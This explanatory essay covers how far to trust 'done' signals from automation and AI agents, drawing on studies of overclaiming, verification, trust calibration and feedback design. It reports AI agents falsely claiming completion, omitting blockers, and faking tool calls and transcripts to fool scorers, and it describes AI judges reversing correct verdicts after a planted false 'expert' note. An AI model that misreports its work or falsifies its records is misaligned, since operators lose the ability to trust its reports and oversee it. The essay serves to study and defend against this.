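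The laboratories also track this problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's scores for its Claude 5 models include "false completion claims" in the system cards, which describe a model's tests at release, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". In the passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released these models in November 2026, so progress on this point has not been steady even among frontier models.

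### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation for why agents claim to have finished work they haven't is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader reads only the agent's summary, an attempt that falsely claims completion scores as well as one that completes the task, and better than one that admits a gap. This makes no difference on easy tasks, which take little effort to do. Longer and more tedious tasks take more effort, but claiming to have done them is as easy as before.

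The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own graders, so its account is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, though it covers only one model. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face also supports this explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents expecting a scorer to read their transcripts had experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Although the case is extreme, it shows the risk in any method that assumes an agent's transcript is accurate.

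OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't refute the explanation, because an agent could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. Smyth and colleagues also describe a variant in which the grader is not at fault. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, training would never have separated the habit of finishing from that of claiming to finish. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two accounts, and they did not test whether training causes overclaiming at all.

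Another possible explanation is that the agent loses track of what happened. In a long session, an early error message may be buried under hundreds of later steps or drop out of the context window. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent treats a tool failure as a minor glitch because it receives only one line of text with no instruction on how to respond. This could well account for some of the reports that Yang and colleagues studied, but nobody has measured how many. It fits the blocked tasks less well. In several of those transcripts, the agent's own program had just printed a line such as "No results found!", and the agent then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. In OverclaimBench, too, the files fitted in the context window, so the agent had room for them, though it may still have lost count.

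A third way a report can be false is that a main agent may repeat a subagent's claim without checking it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can do this. This cannot be the main cause, however, because Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless asked, and in the ordinary OverclaimBench runs it still falsely claimed a complete review 36 times out of 100. The GPT models also misled at nearly the same rate whether the researchers required subagents or prohibited them.

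Lack of ability is also a weak explanation. Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead when they left a review incomplete. An operator who switches to a stronger model may get more of the files read, but has no reason to expect a more honest account of the files left unread.

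## How far to believe a completion signal

An operator can estimate how likely a "done" signal is to be true from how often tasks of that kind succeed and how often the system sends "done" after a failure. The estimate does not depend on how confidently the signal is worded.

### What "done" adds

Suppose that 90% of an operator's delegated tasks reach their goal condition. The system sends "done" after 99% of the successes. It also sends "done" after 60% of the failures, because the message often depends on whether the steps ran, not on their result. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works for 1,000 tasks.

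| | "Done" | No "done" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition holds | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Goal condition does not hold | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

Of the 951 tasks with a "done" signal, 891 (about 93.7%) succeeded, and the other 6.3% were false completions. The operator could already have been 90% confident before the signal arrived, so the signal raised that confidence by less than four percentage points.

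Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. It divides the share of all tasks that succeed and produce a "done" by the share of all tasks that produce a "done":

P(success given "done") = (0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.891 / 0.951 ≈ 0.937

The rule can also use odds, which make it easier to add evidence later. Before the signal, the odds of success are 9 to 1. A success is 1.65 times as likely as a failure to produce a "done" (0.99 / 0.60), so the odds rise to 9 × 1.65, or 14.85 to 1, which is again 93.7%. Statisticians call the 1.65 a likelihood ratio. A lamp that came on after every task would be right 90% of the time, but the operator would learn nothing from it because its ratio would be 1.

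To make the signal more useful, a designer should therefore focus on sending "done" after fewer failures. Sending it after every success, instead of 99% of them, would raise the operator's confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but sending it after 6% of failures, instead of 60%, would raise confidence to 99.3%.

Measured rates can be close to these. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 runs in which AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests and a database showed whether each request had gone through. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and claimed success in 616 of the failed ones. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. In the telecom part of the test, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the same calculation gives 0.4%. Because only one part of the test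 gave the customer this access, Advani does not conclude that it caused the lower rate. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one kind of work applies to another.

### Adding an independent check

Suppose the operator follows each "done" with a test of the outcome, such as reading tank B's level from a separate gauge. The test passes 98% of successes and 10% of failures. Of the 891 true completions, about 873 pass, and of the 60 false ones, 6 pass. Of the 879 tasks that report "done" and pass the test, 873 have succeeded, or about 99.3%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.8 (0.98 / 0.10), so it raises the odds of success from 14.85:1 to about 146:1.

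Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the test still catches 90% of the failures that have already produced a "done". Those failures are not typical. The 40 that produced no "done" may be the obvious ones, such as a pump that tripped, while in the other 60 everything the controller measured looked normal. A test that relies on the same sensor or assumption as the signal can catch many failures overall and still miss most of those 60.

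| Check after "done" | False completions that pass (of 60) | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the same sensor again | 60 | 93.7% |
| Uses another sensor, but half of the false completions have a cause that fools both | 33 | 96.4% |
| Independent | 6 | 99.3% |

The three alarms at Buncefield belong in the first row because they all used the gauge that had stuck. Counting such signals separately produces false confidence. An operator who received three "done" messages from one sensor and multiplied the odds by 1.65 each time would calculate a 97.6% chance that the task was complete, when the correct figure was still 93.7%.

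A check can share an assumption with the task it checks, as well as a sensor. If an AI agent misunderstands a request and then writes its own tests, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass. To judge whether a check is independent, the operator can think of a specific reason "done" could be false, such as a frozen gauge or a misread request, and ask whether the check would then give a different result.

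### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and most checks of a "done" will find nothing wrong. In the example, 6.3% of "done" signals are false and the independent test catches 90% of those, so a check finds a real failure about 5.7% of the time. On average, it saves 5.7% of whatever a missed failure would cost. The check pays when that saving is larger than its own cost:

0.063 × 0.90 × cost of a missed failure > cost of the check

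With these numbers, a check is worthwhile only if a missed failure would waste more than about 18 times as much time as the check takes. For a five-minute check, that is about an hour and a half. The threshold changes sharply with the success rate, even if the signal and the check stay the same.

| Tasks that succeed | "Done" signals that are false | A check pays if a missed failure costs more than |
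|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.7% | 3 times the check |
| 90% | 6.3% | 18 times the check |
| 99% | 0.6% | 183 times the check |

This calculation leaves out false alarms. The test fails 2% of the true completions, about 18 of the 891, as well as 54 real failures, so one failed check in four is a false alarm that someone has to investigate. If investigating a false alarm costs ten times as much as a check, the threshold rises from about 18 to 21. A false alarm can also do harm, for example if the operator responds by repeating a transfer that had worked.

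False alarms make up a larger share of failed checks as failures become rarer. With a 99% success rate, 78% of failed checks would be false alarms, even though the test has not changed. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive.

The estimated loss from a missed failure should include only the extra loss from finding it late, because the operator has to repair the fault in either case. If the damage is already done, as when an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person, a later check can only prevent further damage. Average loss is a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous.

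Operators seldom know the rates, which is the hardest part in practice. They can estimate them by thoroughly checking a random sample of "done" tasks, but small samples leave a lot of doubt. If 3 of 50 "done" reports are false, the best estimate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 16.5%. The threshold could then be as low as 7 times the cost of the check or as high as 85. That range is narrow enough to decide whether to check work on a payment system, or work where the worst outcome is a typing error, but not most work in between.

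### Reading the report, the log or the result

An operator can reread an AI agent's work report, compare it with the log of the agent's actions, or test whether the agent achieved the intended result.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the report | Contradictions, and parts of the request that the report never mentions | Any false claim that sounds plausible |
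| Comparing it with the action log | Claims that the recorded actions contradict or do not support | Errors that left no trace in the log, and faithful reports of work that failed |
| Testing the resulting state | An unmet goal condition, whatever the report claims | Conditions outside the test, side effects, and false accounts of how the agent did the work |

Rereading the agent's report is the easiest check and adds the least assurance, since an agent can describe work it never did as fluently as work it did. Still, a careful reader may notice that a request had four parts and the report covers only three.

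The log is better evidence, but the reader has to know what each entry means. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only one line of the output, which recorded that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. A log can also be false, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident showed.

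Testing the state doesn't rely on the agent's wording or its records, so it comes closest to an independent check, but it can miss problems in conditions the test doesn't cover. Another agent in the same study had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code stopped before adding the indexes to tables that already had a certain kind of key, a condition neither test covered.

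An agent can also reach a correct final state improperly. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the runs a benchmark had scored as successes broke procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. An operator who cares how the agent reached the result needs the log as well as the final state. The log matters most for tasks that change nothing, such as a security review, because they leave no resulting state to test.

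### Automated checkers

Few people have time to compare every report with a long log, so researchers have built programs to do it. Yang and colleagues developed FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a coding agent's report, compares each with the log, labels it faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports that people had already labelled.

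| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Passed claims that were faithful | 96.67% | 90.20% |

These rates imply that about 79.5% of the claims were faithful. A pass from FaithDetector raises confidence in a claim from 79.5% to 96.7%, and a pass from the simple request raises it to 90.2%. Of 1,000 claims, about 205 would be unfaithful, and FaithDetector would miss 27 of them and the simple request 83. The average report contained nearly six claims, so an operator should be less sure of a whole report that has passed than of any one claim in it.

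Some of the disagreements between FaithDetector and the human annotators are about how much proof to demand. One agent stated that installing a software package had created a particular file, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file, but the annotators accepted it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the annotators may have made some of the same errors as the detector, which would make the scores too high.

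Judging whether the whole task succeeded appears to be harder. Advani gave five language models transcripts from the customer-service test and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best model reached 0.64, and giving the models the full task specification did not improve on that. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, regardless of what had happened in the database.

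A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to accompany false successes. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best AI judge's ranking and an expected 10% if the runs were chosen at random. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people review, not to replace the reviewers. The program also depends heavily on vocabulary. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail conversations without retraining.

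The judges in that study included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The scores are also consistent with FaithDetector's results, because FaithDetector uses a newer model and has the easier task of checking one claim at a time against the records.

### Judges that defer to a claim

A judge with tools can check the result directly, so it ought to depend less on anyone's account of it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave four AI judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed around 980 pieces of work from five datasets of database, file, web-search, terminal and software-repair tasks. Automatic tests or other verifiers had already established which attempts had succeeded.

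Each judge assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The added sentence was false whenever the judge had been right.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | With a note against correct verdicts only | With a note against every verdict |
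|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note was always false. The last column is higher because the note was true whenever the judge had been wrong, so it led the judge to correct some of those errors. The note's effect also varied widely between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 reversed 3% of its correct verdicts on software repairs, while Qwen3-235B reversed 77% (36 of 47) on database tasks, though that sample is small.

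In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the other verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but still marked the work as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The Claude judges also reversed somewhat more often when they investigated for longer, so telling them to look harder is unlikely to help.

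The note was deliberately blunt, and real prompts are usually subtler. But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average. A warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

An agent's work report is also a claim of success, though it comes from a less authoritative source than an expert. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about overclaiming. The exception was software repair, where the judges passed 36% of the failed work they had previously identified after seeing a note that claimed success. A sensible precaution, which Brown and colleagues did not test, is to give the judge the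 goal condition and access to the result, but withhold the agent's report until the judge has reached a verdict.

### How people respond to signals of known quality

People usually rely on trust, rather than Bayes' rule, when deciding whether to act on a message. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in an uncertain situation. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. For the "done" signal in the example, that means being about 94% sure the task is complete. Trusting the signal more is overtrust, which leads people to rely on automation when they should not, and trusting it less is distrust, which leads them to reject help they could use.

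Lee and See add two further qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of performance. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they trust a signal that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might believe an agent's "done" for a file copy, doubt it for a security review, and doubt it more after a software update.

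Experiments suggest that resolution is often poor. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to sort products into intact and faulty ones. Half had an aid whose advice was right 90% of the time, and the others had one that was right 70% of the time. The task was designed so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall between the two. The students should therefore have followed the better aid and ignored the worse one, but they relied too little on the first and too much on the second. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not reduce their reliance on the worse one.

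Other studies have found people overruling good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier ship-navigation experiment in which participants followed an aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. In a face-matching study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people working with a system that was 95% accurate did no better on average than the system alone. Eight of them corrected both of its mistakes but also overturned two of its correct answers, which left them at 95%.

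People may respond to signals in proportion to how often the signals are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were likely to be true. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time. Likewise, if "done" signals are alike in risk and in the effort needed to check them, it makes sense to check either all of them or none, rather than 6% because 6% are false.

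These experiments mostly concern advice and alarms, where a person who doubts the machine can use their own judgement on the spot. An operator who doubts a "done" signal has to check the work, which takes effort, so overtrust is probably the greater danger with completion signals. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when faults occur. Once people notice a fault, they may trust the automation too little. Lee and Seppelt report that trust often stays low after the automation has started working well again, and that trust sometimes depends on irrelevant features such as the interface's colours and layout.

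Asking operators how much they trust a system reveals little about what they will do. Pharmer and colleagues found only weak correlations between people's stated trust and how often they followed the advice. Telling operators how reliable the system is seems more useful. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier research in which people who knew an aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately than people who did not, who tended to expect too much of it. For a completion signal, the useful figure is the share of "done" messages that turn out to be false, by type of task. To keep that figure current, someone has to keep checking a few tasks at random, including tasks for which a routine check would not be worth the effort.

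## How much feedback to give, and when

A designer can give the operator a continuous display, a message at each milestone, a message only when something goes wrong, or a single report at the end. More feedback usually lets an operator notice a failure sooner. But it also takes attention away from the operator's other work, and operators who receive too much may stop reading it.

### Norman's argument

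Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, made the best-known case for more feedback. He concludes that poor feedback, not automation itself, is at fault in accidents that critics at the time blamed on "overautomation", which had moved people from controlling machines to watching them. Norman assumes that automation works well in normal conditions. When trouble develops slowly, however, the automation compensates without drawing attention to it. The crew then find out only when the automation reaches its limit, and have little time to work out what is wrong. A human colleague doing the same job would have mentioned the problem much earlier.

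Two of Norman's three aviation cases involve an autopilot. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would normally have made the aircraft turn right. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before it recovered, severely damaged.

The other autopilot case comes from a captain's report dated 1987. An airliner at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel to one side. Neither pilot noticed that the wheel had turned. The flight engineer saw the fuel dropping in one tank although the engines were drawing from another, and mentioned it without knowing the cause. The captain sent the engineer to look at the wing, and then noticed the wheel. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) out of balance.

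The third case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, killing the captain, who had become incapacitated during the approach. The first officer had warned that the aircraft was too low but received no reply. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, rarely replied to such calls. United Airlines had earlier tested a similar situation by having captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

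Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that a crew can lose track of a flight even when a person is at the controls. He then compares a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Norman expects the first officer to say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot makes its corrections without alerting the crew.

This premise is the weakest part of the argument because it is an expectation about what a colleague would do. Norman planned an experiment to test it but had not yet run it. The Cape Cod case also counts partly against it, since the captain was habitually silent and so gave his crew no more information than an autopilot would. Norman answers that a crew with better communication habits would have discovered that the captain was incapacitated. The argument therefore supports the slightly narrower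 conclusion that whoever does the work, person or machine, has to report unusual changes routinely.

Norman also argues convincingly that designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. A designer whose task is to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished once the aircraft stays level. The operator needs feedback only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen.

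### Information that goes unread

In all three cases, the crew already had the information they needed. Autopilots move the same controls that pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turning. Norman acknowledges this and describes an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer also missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, but it suggests that adding another accurate indicator to a cockpit may help very little.

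*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people miss such signs. It cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

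Bainbridge also describes a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. One participant in a later study of AI agents said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task alone.

Even people who look at the right part of a display may not act on what it shows. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eye movements. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the results in 2007.

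During the flight, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. The cockpit display showed the mode correctly. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display while it showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

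A brighter display would probably not have helped those nine pilots, because they had already looked at it. A message such as "aircraft will not descend" might have, since it gives the consequence they failed to work out from the name of the mode. The exact proportions may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers planted the problem, all the pilots flew one type of aircraft, and the second pilot was helping to run the experiment, so some of the usual cross-checking may have been missing. But these were experienced pilots whose job was to monitor the flight, and an operator busy with other work would probably do no better.

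### Experiments with continuous feedback

A driving experiment provides the best support for Norman's position. In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) put 48 drivers in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or keeps a set distance behind a slower vehicle. One version gave separate warnings, while the other continuously showed how close the system was to its operating limits. Drivers with the continuous display relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted on a failure before it became urgent. In a further experiment, a combined visual and auditory display worked better than either alone.

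The continuous display showed drivers how much room for correction remained, which the China Airlines crew could not tell from their silent autopilot. The result is hard to apply to other delegated tasks, because the drivers were already in their seats, with the road in front of them, and could respond at once. Engineers can also calculate the limits of cruise control, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI agent is to misreading a contract. And a simulator session cannot reproduce the months of trouble-free service that worried Bainbridge.

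Results from nuclear control rooms are mixed. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and Saarni, 2002) tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Norway's Halden Reactor Project. One interface used graphics and verbal messages to show what the automation was doing, and the other left operators to infer it. When the automation malfunctioned, the explicit feedback had no clear effect on performance in one experiment, which pointed to specific design changes needed, but it had a clear effect in another. Explicit feedback can evidently help, but providing it is not enough on its own.

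Skjerve continued this work with Gyrd Skraaning in *The quality of human-automation cooperation in human-system interface for nuclear power plants* (2004). Skraaning later ran three more simulator experiments with Greg Jamieson. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports two of them, in which crews performed better when the interface showed the activity of local automation such as controllers and protective devices. In the other experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

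That last result matters most for delegated tasks, because the tank transfer and an AI agent's task are more like automation that works through a procedure than like a single controller. The difference may come from the amount of information. A single controller has a target and a current value, which an operator can take in at a glance, but a procedure has many steps, most of which need no attention. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from components to agents.

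*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) found a similar pattern in tests of a US military framework for showing operators more of a software agent's reasoning. Performance improved in some tests but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on operators' awareness of the situation were small or absent. The tests used quite different displays for the same framework, so the display designs may be part of the problem.

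Some engineers design reliable automation to run unseen, so that operators can use their attention elsewhere. This can save effort if the automation fails safely. But the developers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX 8, intended it to work this way, according to Skraaning and colleagues, who treat the aircraft's fatal accidents as a failure of that design choice.

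### Reporting only exceptions

If most tasks go well and people are bad at watching for rare events, it makes sense to have a machine monitor the tasks and alert the operator only when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's findings on vigilance support this approach. An alarm can monitor a value all night, and its sound can reach an operator who is looking elsewhere.

Exception reporting can also provide the remark that Norman expected from a colleague. In the tank example, the controller masks a leak by pumping harder. The factory uses 8 cubic metres an hour, so an alarm that sounds when the pump delivers more than 10 would detect any leak above 2, long before the level began to fall. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor unusual changes of this kind, and Norman suggests that an autopilot could signal when it is compensating more than usual.

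An alarm helps only if the designer anticipated the condition it detects. Norman points out that any competent programmer could write an alarm for excessive movement of the control wheel, but that the next accident will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. If designers add an alarm for every conceivable fault, and each instrument has its own threshold and buzzer, the operator gets many unreliable warnings. Bainbridge makes the same point about a "proliferation of flashing red lights".

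The main weakness of exception reporting is that silence becomes ambiguous, as it was for the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The Cape Cod crash shows that how much an operator can learn from silence depends on how often it occurs when nothing is wrong. Suppose a healthy captain answers 95% of calls and an incapacitated one answers none. An unanswered call is 20 times as likely if the captain is incapacitated (1 / 0.05). If a healthy captain answers only 10% of calls, it is only 1.1 times as likely (1 / 0.90), and the first officer learns almost nothing from the silence. These percentages are invented, but the first officer in the Cape Cod crash was much closer to the second case.

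An automated system can send a regular signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, to show that it is still working. If a heartbeat normally arrives every five minutes, a missing one alerts the operator to a failed program or a lost connection within about that time. But a program can keep sending heartbeats while its sensor is stuck, as the gauge at Buncefield was, so the signal is more useful if the program sends it only after testing the sensor and the alarm. Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" where an operator has to notice a rare event quickly.

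An operator who responds to an alarm also needs time to understand it. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called back from other work by an alarm has had no such preparation. The alarm therefore needs to come with a short account of recent events, and the process must be able to wait while the operator reads it. Bainbridge concludes that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds.

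### Interruptions from AI agents

Working with an AI agent makes attention harder to manage because the operator often can't predict when the agent will need help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes waits that are brief and unpredictable, and points out that most tools for overseeing agents are designed for users who have time to inspect the work deliberately. Without a good signal, people check for themselves. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), some users of AI tools said they kept switching windows to check progress. Agents left in the background often sat unattended long after they had finished or become stuck.

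Chang and colleagues then compared three kinds of feedback. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The agent was set up to make two mistakes in each column. Participants lost four times as many points for a wrong entry as they gained for a correct one, so they had a reason to check. The first version showed the agent's messages in an ordinary chat window. The second added short text summaries in a small window that stayed visible. The third, Sidekick, added colours and screenshots to that window and replayed the agent's recent actions when the user returned to it. Participants also did both tasks without an agent. Each session lasted eight minutes.

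| Average per session | No agent | Chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet errors | | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Task switches | | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Participants left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, and their arithmetic was no worse. The text window was no clear improvement on chat. One participant found it impossible to calculate and read at the same time, and another said that the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Multiplying the averages suggests that people spent nearly three minutes of each session monitoring the agent with chat and a little under two with Sidekick. But the differences in switching and monitoring time could be due to chance, as could Sidekick's higher total score than chat.

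The study can't show which part of Sidekick helped, because participants received all of it together. Many praised the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so an isolated wrong score could easily have left it green. The replay may have done more to expose such errors. An AI model chose the colour by comparing screenshots from before and after each action, so its mistakes could make a failing task look healthy. Eight minutes is also too short to show whether people would still look at a green window after a month of good results.

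Requests for permission are the most disruptive form of feedback, because the agent stops until somebody answers. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. One user complained that the agent kept asking permission for steps they had already told it to take. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the requests never appeared, and kept a browser window open to approve each step by hand. A third reduced the requests to a single rule, "nothing sends without a human".

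The study reports that checks before or after a run "cost nothing", which is true only in that they don't interrupt the agent. Somebody still has to spend time on them. The finding does suggest reducing interruptions by settling predictable questions before the task starts and reserving requests during the task for decisions that nobody could have made earlier. *Calm Agent* (2026) adds that a clarification, a decision and an unsolicited suggestion demand different amounts of attention. An agent could therefore save its suggestions for the end but ask at once for a decision that is holding up the work. The NRC similarly accepts unobtrusive messages for changes that can wait.

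When an agent guesses to fill a gap in its instructions, no alarm sounds because nothing has failed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find such choices in the record of a long task and point users to the evidence. A monitor that could do this would extend exception reporting beyond faults to decisions the operator might want to reverse.

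### Checking at milestones or at the end

Many agents work through a whole task and leave the operator to check it at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use such agents for tasks like booking travel and editing images, and seven of them disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it repeated every later step.

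Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that determines when the agent should stop for a check. Frequent checks take up the user's time, but with infrequent checks, one early mistake can spoil many later steps. The model compares the expected time for each possible schedule, including the time to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work.

A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, every check takes one minute, and everything after the first mistake in a stretch has to be redone. If *p* is the chance that a step is right, the expected number of steps to redo in a stretch of *n* steps is:

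*n* − *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*)

The table adds the time for checks to the expected time for redoing work. It leaves out the time spent finding errors and any new mistakes made while correcting them.

| Evenly spaced checks | Extra minutes if each step is 95% reliable | Extra minutes if each step is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
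| 30, after every step | 31.5 | 30.3 |

With the less reliable agent, three checks save six minutes compared with a single check at the end. With the more reliable one, two checks save less than a minute, which is hardly worth the interruption. Checking every step is by far the worst choice for both agents. The best number of checks therefore falls as agents improve, unless a mistake does harm beyond the time needed to redo the work.

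In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. The model's schedule of checks cut average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and accuracy in advance, which made the comparison fair, but the saving may not carry over to a real agent. They also justified the study by citing agents that failed most multi-step tasks, and current agents are far more reliable.

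Their model assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise it. In the earlier study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed the odd result but overlooked the original mistake, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself. Progress messages could also mislead them. One agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July as a trip's start date, while the screenshot showed 9 July.

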